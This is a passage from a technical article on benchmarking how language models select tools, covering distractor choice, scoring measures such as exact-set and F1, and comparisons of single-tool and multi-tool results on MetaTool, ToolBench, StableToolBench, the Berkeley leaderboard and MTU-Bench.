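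The researchers also studied calls in failed runs that brought the model no closer to an answer. In 78% of these calls, the model had already retrieved a tool that would have helped. It usually picked a tool from its most recent searches (74% of such calls). When a helpful tool was available, the model had found it more than two searches earlier in 45% of cases. The order in which tools reach a model can therefore affect its choice, as can their number and similarity.

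### A procedure for choosing distractors

These results suggest a way to build lists on which single-tool and multi-tool scores can be compared:

1. Write a query that needs two tools, then a single-tool query for each of them. Use the same list for all three.
2. Look for distractors among the tools with the closest descriptions, the tools that a retriever returns for each query, and the tools that several models wrongly chose in a trial run. The HONOR team finds training examples in the last of these ways, because a model learns little from wrong answers that it can easily reject.
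3. Check each distractor against each query. If it could do the job, add it to the label or take it off the list. Tools that models often choose "wrongly" need the most care, since some of them will be valid answers.
4. Include the same number of close rivals for each correct tool and fill the remaining places with unrelated tools.
5. To test the effect of length, add only unrelated tools and keep the queries the same.
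6. For the no-suitable-tool case, remove the correct tool and anything that could replace it, but keep the close rivals that can't do the job.
7. Run each query with the list in several random orders.
8. Publish the length of every list and the score that guessing would give.

For the Lisbon examples, the list might have ten tools. The forecast tool and the restaurant booking tool are each correct for at least one query. An archive of past weather, an air-quality tool and a tool for sea conditions could be mistaken for the forecast tool. Tools for restaurant reviews, hotel booking and food delivery could be mistaken for the restaurant booking tool. The other two are a currency converter and a job search.

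The umbrella question needs only the forecast tool, and "Book an indoor table for two at Casa Azul on Saturday evening" needs only the booking tool. The request for an outdoor table if it will be dry needs both. All three queries come with the same ten tools, so differences in the tool list can't explain a difference in scores. Guessing would still favor the single-tool queries, because a random guess has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right tool but a 1 in 45 chance of picking the right pair.

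Removing the forecast tool makes the umbrella question a test of whether the model recognizes that no available tool fits, with the weather archive as a plausible wrong choice. The request that needs both tools is harder to score, because a model could reasonably book an indoor table to be safe, ask the user what to do, or explain that it can't check the weather. The benchmark should leave this query out unless it accepts all three responses.

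## Scoring the selection

After a model has chosen from the list, the benchmark has to turn its choice into a score. The strictest rule, the exact-set score, gives a point only when the model names every correct tool and no others. Huang and colleagues call their version the Correct Selection Rate (CSR):

CSR = (1/|Y|) × Σ I[A(y) = S]

Here Y is the collection of the model's answers, one per query. A(y) is the set of tools named in answer y, and S is the labeled set of tools for that query. I is 1 if the two sets match and 0 if they don't.

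Partial-credit measures also give points for answers that are nearly right. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the chosen tools that are in the label and recall is the share of the label's tools that the model chose. In *MTU-Bench*, Wang and colleagues use an overlap score, which divides the number of tools in both the answer and the label by the number in at least one of them. The table applies all five measures to a query whose label is {TripTool, WeatherTool}.

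| Model's answer | Exact-set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherTool | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| WeatherTool, MusicTool | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| TripTool, WeatherTool, MusicTool | 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| TripTool, WeatherTool | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The exact-set score is the same for the first three answers, although the third would let an agent finish the job with one unneeded call. F1 separates them, but a model can have a high average F1 without finishing any task. A model that always selects only one of the two tools it needs has an F1 of 0.67 and an exact-set score of 0. These measures do not depend on what an extra call does, so an unneeded weather lookup lowers a score as much as an unneeded payment.

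On single-tool queries where the model must name one tool, all five measures give the same score, 0 or 1. Partial credit can therefore raise only multi-tool scores, so a group that reports F1 will show a smaller gap between single-tool and multi-tool queries than one that reports exact matches.

The scoring program also has to find the answer in the model's text, because MetaTool prompts the model for an explanation as well as a choice. On two-tool queries, Huang and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it contained fewer than two tool names, compared it with the label if it contained two, and read it themselves if it contained more. A model might name the right pair and then explain why it rejected a third tool. Lee and colleagues later had GPT-4.1-mini judge the unclear cases. On queries with no suitable tool, they also required the word "None", so an invented tool name no longer counted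 as a correct refusal.

### What set size does to the score

A random guess is usually less likely to be right when the label contains more tools. With ten tools on the list, a guess at a pair is right 1 time in 45, and a guess at a set of three is right 1 time in 120.

Good models seldom guess, so the need to find every tool affects their scores more than chance does. As with a retriever, a model that finds each needed tool with probability p, independently of the others, finds all k tools with probability pᵏ. The k-th root of an exact-set score therefore gives the per-tool rate, so 64% on pairs corresponds to 80% per tool.

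Huang and colleagues' breakdown of answers to their two-tool queries allows a rough test of whether finding one tool is independent of finding the other. ChatGPT named both tools in 88.3% of its answers and only one in another 4.0%, so it found about 90.3% of the labelled tools. Under independence it would have found both 81.5% of the time, nearly 7 points below its actual rate. Six of the eight models exceeded the rate predicted under independence, by 6 to 14 points. A likely reason is that some queries are clear about both needs and others are vague about both, so a model tends to find both tools or neither.

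The share of complete selections can also fall below pᵏ. Vicuna-33b found 73.0% of the labelled tools, which would give 53.3% complete pairs if it found each tool independently, but it completed only 48.7%. It often named one correct tool and stopped, so finding one tool made it less likely to name the other.

Independence fails most clearly when calls run in sequence, because a wrong early result spoils the input of every later call. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) tested models on over 1,800 such sequences. The four best models reached the right answer about 75% of the time when one call depended on another, and much less often when there were two or more dependencies.

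*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* allows for guessing by using log₂(observed success / random success) to judge how many tools a retriever should show. Applied to exact-set scores on ten tools, this measure gives 3.0 bits for 80% on single tools and 4.8 bits for 64% on pairs, so the pair result looks better despite its lower success rate. However, the maximum is 3.3 bits for single tools and 5.5 bits for pairs, and as fractions of these maximums the two results are almost equal, at 0.90 and 0.88.

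### Telling the model how many tools to pick

Some models did much better on MetaTool's two-tool queries when the prompt required exactly two tools than when it allowed up to two. The table shows the percentage of answers in each group.

| Model | Free choice: both right | Free choice: one tool, right | Free choice: two tools, one right | Required to pick two: both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 88.28 | 3.03 | 1.01 | 88.53 |
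| Vicuna-13b | 83.70 | 1.01 | 8.05 | 78.47 |
| Llama2-13b | 81.49 | 0.00 | 11.07 | 77.87 |
| Vicuna-33b | 48.69 | 48.49 | 0.20 | 91.15 |
| Vicuna-7b | 44.06 | 25.55 | 7.04 | 64.34 |
| Koala-13b | 39.03 | 1.61 | 20.32 | 25.10 |
| Llama2-7b | 35.69 | 21.98 | 8.87 | 57.34 |
| ChatGLM2 | 20.20 | 36.57 | 13.94 | 23.34 |

When the prompt stated how many tools to choose, Vicuna-33b moved from fourth place to first. Without that number, it had named only one of the two correct tools in nearly half of its answers, but it could usually name the second when the prompt required two. Huang and colleagues conclude that such models can select several tools but need to know the number in advance, which an agent usually doesn't.

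ChatGLM2 also stopped at one correct tool in over a third of its answers, but telling it how many tools to choose raised its score by only 3 points, apparently because it didn't recognize the second tool. Testing models with and without that number thus separates those that stop early from those that can't find the other tool, which a single exact-set score can't do.

Three models did worse when they had to pick two tools. They had rarely stopped at one correct tool before, so they had little to gain from the requirement, but that doesn't explain why Koala-13b lost 14 points. The change of wording may itself have affected the scores, and could also account for some of the gains.

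MetaTool's single-tool prompt also reveals the number, since it tells the model that it can choose only one tool. This gives the single-tool queries an advantage in a comparison with the free two-tool prompt. The people who took the same tests had no such help, because the researchers mixed the kinds of question together and let them pick zero, one or two tools each time. The participants matched the label on 66% of the two-tool queries, above the models' average of 55% but below ChatGPT's 88%.

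### What a set of names leaves out

Because a set has no order, Wang and colleagues measure order separately in *MTU-Bench*, with

TO = t × |LCS| / |GT|, where t = cos((π/2) × i / |Pred|)

GT is the labelled sequence, Pred is the model's sequence, and LCS is the longest series of tools that appears in both in the same order. The factor t lowers the score when that series starts late, at position i in the model's sequence (counting from 0). For the request to book a table outdoors if Saturday will be dry, a model that searches for music and then correctly checks the forecast and books the table gets cos(π/6), or 0.87. A model that books before checking the forecast gets at most 0.5. The measure makes sense only for sequential use, because it would also halve the score for a parallel request if the model called the tools in the other order.

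A set also ignores repetition. One example in *NESTFUL* is to find the difference between the squares of 4 and 3, which takes two calls to the squaring tool and one to the subtraction tool. The set has only two tool names, so a model that squares just one of the numbers still gets full marks. *SEAL* (2024) proposes counting repeated calls as separate events while ignoring their order. *Live API-Bench* (2025) computes precision and recall by position in the sequence.

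Some scores also ignore extra calls. In *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026), the tool-selection score checks only whether each expected tool appears at least once, so a model could earn full marks by calling every available tool. The paper uses this score as a diagnostic alongside answer accuracy.

A single label also leaves out valid substitutes, so a model loses points for choosing one. Scoring only the tool choice has the opposite effect when the parameters are wrong, because the model gets credit for calls that would fail. Basu and colleagues scored the same outputs in five ways, and the results show how much parameters matter. The models below had three worked examples in the prompt.

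| What the score checks | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the functions (F1) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Names of the parameters (F1) | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Calls that match in full, with their values | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Whole sequences that match | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Final answers that are right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Llama scores slightly below GPT-4o on function names but reaches the right final answer about a fifth as often. The two larger models reach the right answer about twice as often as they reproduce the reference sequence. Basu and colleagues explain that models may reach the answer by another route, such as multiplying by 0.5 where the reference divides by 2.

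### Other ways to score

Four alternatives check more than the names of the tools. Each needs something that a plain selection benchmark doesn't have.

| Method | What the benchmark needs | Queries it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the call's parsed syntax | Reference calls with definite inputs | Single-tool queries and parallel use |
| Step-by-step credit | A reference for each step | Sequential use with one sensible route |
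| A model as judge | Written criteria and a reliable judge | Requests with many routes or open-ended answers |
| Checking the final state | Running tools and a record to inspect | Tasks that change something, with one tool or several |

#### Matching the call

The Berkeley leaderboard parses each call and compares it with a reference, so differences in spacing don't matter. *Notation Matters* (2026) points out that this method avoids the cost and variability of a model judge. Parallel calls also need a rule for pairing them with the reference calls. A judge prompt in *UniACE* (2026), which follows the leaderboard's standards, compares the two groups as sets and requires the same number of calls in each.

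Simple pairing can go wrong when the reference allows extra inputs. Suppose it contains weather(Oslo) and weather(Oslo, Saturday), and a model makes the same two calls in the opposite order. A program that accepts the first fit will pair the model's Saturday call with weather(Oslo), and the remaining call lacks the date needed to match weather(Oslo, Saturday). *AuditKIT* (2026) uses the pairing that matches the most calls, so both count. It also accepts several reference routes for one query, which helps with substitutes.

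*AuditKIT* separately scores whether the model made independent calls in the same turn. A model that makes them one at a time loses points even if it completes the task, so this score measures efficiency more than correctness.

#### Credit for each step

*MTU-Bench* scores conversations in several ways. Suppose a conversation has four turns and the model errs only in the second. Its strict success rate is 0 and its average over turns is 0.75. A softer measure gives a correct turn j that follows an error a score of 1 − e^−(j−i), where i is the most recent wrong turn. The four turns then score 1, 0, 0.63 and 0.86, for an average of 0.62. Wang and colleagues reason that an error does more harm to the turns just after it than to later ones.

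Scoring each step shows where a sequence of tool calls failed, but comparing the steps with a fixed reference penalizes other valid sequences. *TIER* (2026), a scoring scheme for training models, gives the highest reward to any valid sequence that reaches the right answer, regardless of its length or which equivalent APIs it uses. It grades only failed sequences in detail, by whether the tool names exist, the inputs fit the schema and the calls run.

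#### A model as judge

A judge can accept routes that the benchmark's builders didn't foresee, but its standards may be loose or unstable. For instance, ToolBench's judge counted tasks as passed when it judged them unsolvable. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) corrected this by keeping only solvable tasks.

Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts read the full records of 496 runs and compare their own verdicts with the official ones. On the two benchmarks that used model judges, the experts agreed with the official verdicts on 87% of runs for MCP-Atlas and 69% for LiveMCPBench, another set of tasks on MCP servers. Agreement was 80% for the Berkeley leaderboard, which uses syntax and state checks, and 90% for τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks a database and the wording of replies. The tasks differed and so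 did one of the models, so these figures can't be used to rank the scoring methods.

The researchers also ran LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times with the same setup, and the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. On each run, the benchmark's scoring program has a model write new criteria for every task and then give a verdict. The tested model's behavior also varied, so the judge doesn't account for the whole spread. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, compared with about 4.7 if a weighted coin toss had decided each task. A difference of a few points between two models on one run therefore means little.

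#### Checking the final state

This method checks what changed, regardless of which calls the model made. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) explains its advantage with a request to add 20 units of fuel to a tank. A model that adds 20 and then 10 has made the reference call but leaves the wrong amount in the tank. A model that adds 10 twice leaves the right amount without making the reference call. The benchmark also checks the calls, and lowers the efficiency score for redundant duplicates.

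A state check can't score the question about needing an umbrella, because looking up a forecast changes nothing. It can also reward inaction. In one τ²-Bench task, a user asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without using the return tool. The expected final database was the same as the starting one, so the agent passed.

Checks on the reply can be wrong too. Another user canceled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 and made all the expected calls, but the check looked for "1628", a total that included canceled flights.

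Because neither the calls nor the final state is enough alone, the training system in *EnvFactory* adds a score for each and subtracts a penalty for long sequences. In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, a program first inspects the state after each turn. A model then judges only qualities such as how clearly the agent communicated, and it can't overturn a failed state check. Experts agreed with 401 of 420 verdicts, and in the other 19 the benchmark had failed a run that the experts would have passed. The same team designed the tasks and the scoring, so the checks may fit these tasks better than tasks designed by others.

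## Comparing the difficulty of single-tool and multi-tool sets

Benchmarks that score models on both single-tool and multi-tool queries give conflicting results about which are harder. On MetaTool, ChatGPT scored 19 points higher on two-tool queries than on single-tool ones. In the original ToolBench results, the strongest models did best on tasks that combine several tools from one category. On MTU-Bench, nearly every model did worse when it needed several tools. In each benchmark, the single-tool and multi-tool sets differ in more than the number of correct tools, and these differences explain much of the conflict.

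### MetaTool: two tests with different distractors

On MetaTool's single-tool queries, ChatGPT chose the labeled tool 69.05% of the time when the options included the tools most similar to it. On the two-tool queries, it chose both labeled tools 88.28% of the time. Each score has a sampling error of about 3 points either way, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

If each tool had been as hard to find in the two-tool test as in the single-tool test, ChatGPT would have found both about 48% of the time (0.69²). It actually found both 88% of the time, which implies that it found each one about 94% of the time (√0.88). Each tool was therefore much easier to find in the two-tool test, where the distractors were unrelated to the correct tools.

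The tools also differ, because the two-tool labels all come from the 15 tools that replaced the most plugins. ChatGPT scored 75.1% on single-tool queries for those tools when all 15 were on the list, which would predict about 56% on pairs. That is far below 88%, so the choice of tools doesn't explain the gap either. The distractors are the most likely cause, but Huang and colleagues ran only two of the four tests needed to confirm it.

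| | Similar distractors | Unrelated distractors |
|---|---|---|
| One correct tool | 69.05% | No test |
| Two correct tools | No test | 88.28% |

The other models from 2023 don't show a consistent effect of set size. The average score over all eight was 56.9% with one tool and 55.1% with two, and only three models did better with two. Llama2-13b came last on the similar-tools test with 44.1% but third on the two-tool test with 81.5%, while Vicuna-7b fell from first to fifth.

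Part of this reshuffling comes from the prompts. Only the single-tool prompt revealed how many tools to choose. When the two-tool prompt required exactly two, the average rose to 63.3%, and five of the eight models did better on it than on the similar-tools test.

The single-tool scores depended heavily on the prompt. Adding five worked examples raised ChatGPT's score with similar tools to 72.9% but lowered Vicuna-7b's from 73.5% to 63.7%. The researchers didn't try worked examples on the two-tool test, partly because they had too few queries to draw them from.

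### Why people scored lower on two tools

People did worst on the two-tool queries. In questionnaires of 10 or 15 questions from Huang and colleagues, participants' answers matched the label on 66% of these queries, compared with 86% of queries with similar tools, 91% of those with a tool list for a particular kind of user and 96% of those with no suitable tool.

Some drop is expected, because someone who finds each tool 86% of the time would find both about 74% of the time. The remaining 8 points, from 74% to the observed 66%, may be noise. The researchers collected 240 valid responses but don't say whether a response was one answer or a whole questionnaire. If it was one answer, each test had about 60 answers, and the 66% could be off by 12 points in either direction.

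When a query had no suitable tool, people almost always rejected all the unrelated tools on its list, so they probably didn't add many unrelated tools to their two-tool answers either. More likely, their mistake was often to choose only one of the two labeled tools.

A person might carelessly stop after finding one tool that fits. Or the label might include a tool that the query doesn't need. For example, a query generated for JobTool and MusicTool might read "I start a new job on Monday, so find me some upbeat music for the commute." Most people would choose only MusicTool, but a model might choose both because the word "job" appears.

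ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the two-tool queries from pairs of tool descriptions, so ChatGPT may be unusually good at picking up such hints. Its 88% would then partly measure how well it agrees with the models that wrote the queries. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the result to an advantage they think models have in intricate language tasks such as multiple-choice questions.

The individual answers could help settle this, but the published results give only the totals. If most people who missed the label gave the same other answer, the label is probably wrong. If their answers varied, carelessness is more likely.

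The description printed for FinanceTool is about history, which could be another source of disagreement. If the dataset contains the same mistake, it affects 14 of the 105 tool pairs. Participants who read the descriptions would have had trouble with queries for those pairs, whereas a model might have relied on the tool's name.

### Newer models on MetaTool

Lee and colleagues tested newer models on MetaTool with the original tool names. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

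| Model | One tool, similar distractors | Two tools, unrelated distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.6 | 72.2 | −7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.6 | 85.1 | +9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.0 | 77.3 | +7.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 61.5 | 78.7 | +17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 78.3 | +18.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 55.0 | 79.1 | +24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.7 | 75.1 | +26.4 |

Six of the seven models scored higher on the two-tool test than on the similar-tools test, and the smallest models gained the most. Scores span only 13 points on the two-tool test, compared with 31 on the similar-tools test, so the two-tool test does little to separate strong models from weak ones. Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, beat GPT-4.1-mini on the two-tool test but trailed it by 31 points on the similar-tools test.

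All seven models also beat the human score of 66% on the two-tool test, but none reached the human score of 86% on the test with similar tools. Qwen2.5-3B is unlikely to understand requests for two tools better than people do while being far worse at telling similar tools apart. Its 75.1% on the two-tool test therefore adds to the suspicion that some labels follow cues in the wording more than what a user would need. People and models were also tested under different conditions, since the human questionnaire mixed several kinds of question.

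GPT-4.1-mini is the exception in the table, but its deficit isn't stable. Renaming the tools raised its two-tool score by 12.1 points, which would put it above its original score with similar tools.

These scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2023. Lee and colleagues report 199 tools, while the original paper reports 195, and they used a model to settle unclear answers.

### ToolBench: the first results

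ToolBench measures whether a model completes a task with real services. Its test set has six groups. Three groups of 200 tasks each need a single tool: one uses tools from the training data, another new tools from familiar categories, and the third new tools from new categories. Two groups of 200 combine tools from the same category, and one group of 100 combines tools from the same collection. In the main test, Qin and colleagues gave each model the APIs that ChatGPT had used to write the request, so the models hardly had to search for tools.

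The researchers compared two ways of doing a task. With ReAct, the model follows one line of reasoning and tool calls to the end. With tree search, it can go back to an earlier step and try something else when a line isn't working. The table shows ChatGPT's pass rates, the share of tasks that the benchmark's judge counted as completed.

| Group | ReAct | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Single tool, tools from the training data | 41.5% | 54.5% |
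| Single tool, new tools in familiar categories | 44.0% | 65.0% |
| Single tool, new categories | 44.5% | 60.5% |
| Same category, tools from the training data | 42.5% | 75.0% |
| Same category, new categories | 46.5% | 71.5% |
| Same collection | 22.0% | 62.0% |

With ReAct, single-tool and same-category tasks look about equally hard, and same-collection tasks look much harder. With tree search, same-category tasks look easiest. GPT-4 with tree search shows a similar pattern, scoring 60.0% to 71.5% on the single-tool groups, 77.5% and 79.5% on the same-category groups, and 71.0% on the same-collection group.

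Qin and colleagues concluded that tree search helps most on harder tasks because it explores more options. To check that the gain didn't come only from extra attempts, they repeated ReAct until it had used the same budget as tree search. Repeated ReAct passed 49.4% of same-category tasks, and tree search passed 70.6%. Their explanation depends on the judge that decided which tasks passed.

### What StableToolBench found

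The judge, a version of GPT-3.5, first decided whether a task was solvable and then whether the answer solved it. Unclear cases were decided partly at random, and a task the judge considered unsolvable always passed, whatever the model answered.

Guo and colleagues reran ChatGPT three times with each method on the first single-tool group, which has 200 tasks.

| | Single line of reasoning | Tree search |
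|---|---|---|
| Tasks the judge called unsolvable | 23 to 40 | 54 to 68 |
| Answers the judge accepted as solutions | 16 to 20 | 17 to 22 |
| Pass rate | 31.5% to 37.5% | 46.5% to 55.0% |

The tasks were the same in every run, so the number of unsolvable ones should not have changed. Tree search solved barely more tasks than the single line of reasoning, and its higher pass rate came almost entirely from automatic and random passes. In one tree-search run, 101 tasks passed, but the judge accepted only 17 answers. Tree search may make more tasks look impossible because it leaves a longer record of failed attempts.

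This rerun took place in February 2024, after many of the services had stopped working, so the original runs probably solved more tasks. To measure how well the APIs in ToolBench still worked, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to them, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the failed calls went to services that were no longer available, and some lacked authorization.

StableToolBench addresses both problems by replacing the live services with a server that first looks for a stored response to the same call. If there is none, the server tries the real API, and if that fails, GPT-4 Turbo imitates the API using the API's documentation and up to five real examples. The server then stores the response for future runs. The stored collection had 164,980 responses after filtering. When the researchers disabled half of the working tools, scores barely changed.

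They also removed tasks that looked unsolvable. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 judged every task, and according to the paper, a task stayed only if all three rated it solvable. GPT-4 Turbo then judged the answers.

| Group | Original tasks | Solvable tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 600 | 474 | 79% |
| Same category | 400 | 230 | 58% |
| Same collection | 100 | 61 | 61% |

The filter also makes mistakes. On 100 tasks, Gemini Pro matched human verdicts on solvability 82% of the time, GPT-4 Turbo 80% and Claude 2 71%. Some of the discarded tasks were therefore probably solvable.

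### Did automatic passes make multi-tool tasks look easier?

The same-category groups had twice as large a share of unsolvable tasks as the single-tool groups, so they could have gained more from automatic passes. A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. If u is the share of unsolvable tasks and s is the pass rate on the rest, the reported pass rate is:

pass rate = u + (1 − u) × s

ChatGPT's tree-search average was 60.0% on single-tool tasks, where u = 0.21 gives s = 49%, and 73.3% on same-category tasks, where u = 0.425 gives s = 53%. The gap between the two sets is therefore 13 points in the averages but 4 points in s. On same-collection tasks, s is 38%, the lowest of the three.

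This calculation assumes that the original judge would have called the same tasks unsolvable as the later filter did, and it ignores the random passes. Guo and colleagues counted automatic passes in only one single-tool group. It is established that the old rule passed unsolvable tasks, but only inferred that this produced the same-category lead.

The table compares the original and corrected results with tree search. The average for each type of task is weighted by the number of tasks in each group.

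| Model | Version of the test | Single tool | Same category | Same collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Original, 2023 | 60.0% | 73.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4 | Original, 2023 | 66.2% | 78.5% | 71.0% |
| ToolLLaMA | Original, 2023 | 60.0% | 77.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | StableToolBench, 2024 | 64.5% | 55.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | StableToolBench, 2024 | 58.5% | 54.9% | 66.4% |
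| ToolLLaMA | StableToolBench, 2024 | 47.6% | 42.1% | 53.6% |

On the corrected test, single-tool tasks are easier than same-category ones for all three models. This fits the idea that automatic passes had inflated the same-category scores. But Guo and colleagues changed the tasks, the judge and the services at the same time, so we can't attribute the reversal to the filter alone.

The same-collection tasks now look easiest, which is surprising because they combine several tools. GPT-3.5's score of 73.8% comes from only 61 tasks and could be off by 11 points in either direction. The published margin of 2.3 points covers only differences between repeated judgments of one run. Without tree search, GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% on these tasks, slightly below its 51.1% on single-tool ones.

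The filter may also have removed the hardest same-collection tasks, or the remaining tasks may consist mostly of independent requests, where one failure doesn't cause the others to fail. Neither explanation has direct evidence. The same research group later changed the test again and got a more informative result.

### The same tasks with a new simulator

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) replaced GPT-4 Turbo's simulation of the services with a small model trained first on real API requests and responses, then on StableToolBench's stored responses. On 158 new queries whose services still worked, scores with an earlier version of this simulator closely matched those with the real services, while scores with GPT-4o as the simulator were much lower. The paper also changed the judge to GPT-4o.

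| Model, with tree search | Single tool | Same category | Same collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.4% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.0% | 25.8% | 20.2% |
| ToolLLaMA | 27.7% | 21.1% | 18.6% |

When the simulator and the judge changed, the same-collection tasks went from easiest to hardest. ToolLLaMA's score on them fell from 53.6% to 18.6%, although the model and the tasks were the same. Its scores on the other two types of task fell by about 20 points. Because the ranking of task types can reverse in this way, the benchmark doesn't measure a fixed difference in difficulty between them.

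The researchers also scored the final answers alone, using a judge trained to decide whether an answer meets the request. By this measure, GPT-4o without tree search completed 44.5% of single-tool tasks and 50.0% of same-category tasks. By the usual pass rate, it did slightly better on single-tool tasks (34.0%) than on same-category tasks (31.2%). It did worst on same-collection tasks by both measures.

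In more recent tests that require models to choose the tools, GPT-4.1 on StableToolBench and GPT-5.5 searching about 16,000 tools also scored much higher on single-tool tasks than on multi-tool tasks. These gaps are wider than in most tests that supply the right APIs, which suggests that finding the tools causes much of the difficulty. But both studies score against fixed labels, so some of the gap probably comes from counting valid substitute tools as errors.

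### The Berkeley leaderboard: functions offered and calls needed

The single-tool and multi-tool sets in ToolBench and MetaTool differ in several ways at once. The basic single-turn tests in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard separate two of these differences, the number of functions the model can see and the number of calls the query requires.

| | One call needed | Several calls needed |
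|---|---|---|
| One function offered | Simple | Parallel |
| Several functions offered | Multiple | Parallel multiple |

In the "simple" category, the model sees only one function, so the test is whether it fills in the inputs correctly. In the "multiple" category, it chooses one function out of two to four. In the "parallel" category, it calls one function several times. For example, "What is the forecast for Lisbon and for Porto?" is a single-tool query that takes two calls to the same forecast function.

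In the "parallel multiple" category, the model sees several functions and must work out how many times to call each, if at all. A query could need three calls to one function, so a query in this category isn't necessarily multi-tool. To compare single-tool and multi-tool queries, a researcher would have to sort the category by the number of different functions in the correct answer.

Suppose a model scored 95% on simple queries, 91% on multiple, 88% on parallel and 80% on parallel multiple. Adding functions would lower the score by 4 points, and adding calls would lower it by 7. If the two effects added up, the last score would be 84%. The extra 4-point drop would suggest that handling both at once adds difficulty beyond the two separate effects.

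The real categories use different queries, so a gap between their scores can also reflect how hard those queries are. The lists are also short. Choosing among four functions is easier than choosing among dozens of tools, so a high score in the "multiple" category doesn't show how a model would do on a long list of similar tools.

Later versions of the leaderboard added multi-turn conversations and tasks such as web search. These additions make the overall score a better measure of how well a model works as an agent, but they make it harder to see the effect of tool count. The overall score combines all the categories, so two models with the same total can have quite different gaps between their scores on single-call and multi-call tasks.

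### MTU-Bench: four settings and two sets of measures

MTU-Bench varies the number of tools and turns. Wang and colleagues built it from existing dialogue collections, and experts checked each test example. The version published in 2025 reports an average score for each setting, on models from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | One turn, one tool | One turn, several tools | Several turns, one tool | Several turns, several tools |
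|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.0 | 68.7 | 63.1 | 61.8 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 72.9 | 47.1 | 60.3 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 56.8 | 38.3 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 72.1 | 29.8 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.4 | 35.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

All five models scored lower with several tools than with one, but the scores average different measures. The single-turn, single-tool score averages measures of the choice of tool and the choice of inputs. The single-turn, multi-tool score averages the overlap between the chosen and correct tools with a score for their order, and ignores the inputs.

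With one turn and one tool, GPT-4 chose the right tool for 95.8% of the queries but got the inputs right for only 52.1%, so its average of 74.0 is low mainly because of the inputs. With several tools, its overlap score for tool choice was 66.9%. The gap in tool choice is 29 points, compared with 5 points between the published averages. For GLM-4-Plus, the gap in tool choice is 50 points, compared with 26. An exact-set score would probably widen these gaps, since the overlap score gives partial credit.

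The conversations with several turns allow a fairer comparison, because both settings report the share of turns that the model handled correctly.

| Model | One tool | Several tools | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.7% | 68.8% | 4.9 |
| Qwen-Max | 65.0% | 56.3% | 8.7 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 72.0% | 49.2% | 22.8 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 68.1% | 44.8% | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5% | 16.1% | 34.4 |
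| LLaMA3-70B | 62.2% | 26.9% | 35.2 |

The loss from single-tool to multi-tool sets ranges from 5 to 35 points, depending on the model. GLM-4-Plus did almost as well as GPT-4 with one tool but fell 20 points behind with several.

The errors suggest that much of the loss in performance comes from choosing the wrong tools. The researchers sorted the errors of five models in these conversations into wrong tools, wrong inputs and wrong formats. Wrong tools made up 30% to 48% of the errors in single-tool conversations and 55% to 81% in multi-tool conversations. For GPT-4, the share rose from 30% to 55%.

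The test is small. Its published percentages are consistent with about 50 queries in the single-turn, single-tool setting, 54 single-tool conversations and 42 multi-tool conversations. GPT-4 got every turn right in 29.6% of the single-tool conversations (16 of 54) and 31.0% of the multi-tool ones (13 of 42). One conversation changes the multi-tool figure by more than 2 points.

The benchmark's "hard" test set, which includes confusing tools and long inputs, also shows how unreliable small samples can be. Most scores are lower on it, but with one turn and one tool, GPT-4 rose from 74.0 to 77.9, GLM-4-Plus from 72.9 to 82.7 and DeepSeek V2.5 from 68.8 to 80.8. Either the added difficulties have little effect on strong models when only one tool is needed, or the queries in that set happened to be easier.

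### Designing a fair comparison

The ten-tool list in the Lisbon example already keeps the distractors and the list length the same for one tool and for two. Building queries in families extends this to larger sets. Each family starts with three tools that someone might use in one request, such as the forecast tool, the restaurant booking tool and the currency converter on that list. The group writes one request for each tool:

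- "Do I need an umbrella in Lisbon on Saturday?"
- "Book an indoor table for two at Casa Azul on Saturday evening."
- "How much is £60 in euros?"

It then joins these three single-tool requests into three two-tool queries and one three-tool query, changing the wording as little as possible. The wording that points to each tool therefore stays nearly the same. All seven queries come with the same ten tools, and within each set size, every required tool appears equally often. The joined queries may sound artificial, but rewriting them more naturally could make it easier or harder to tell which tools they need.

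If a benchmark keeps the list length fixed while varying the number of correct tools, the number of wrong tools also changes a little. In a list of ten, a single-tool query has nine wrong tools and a three-tool query has seven. In a list of 30, the counts are 29 and 27, and the difference hardly matters.

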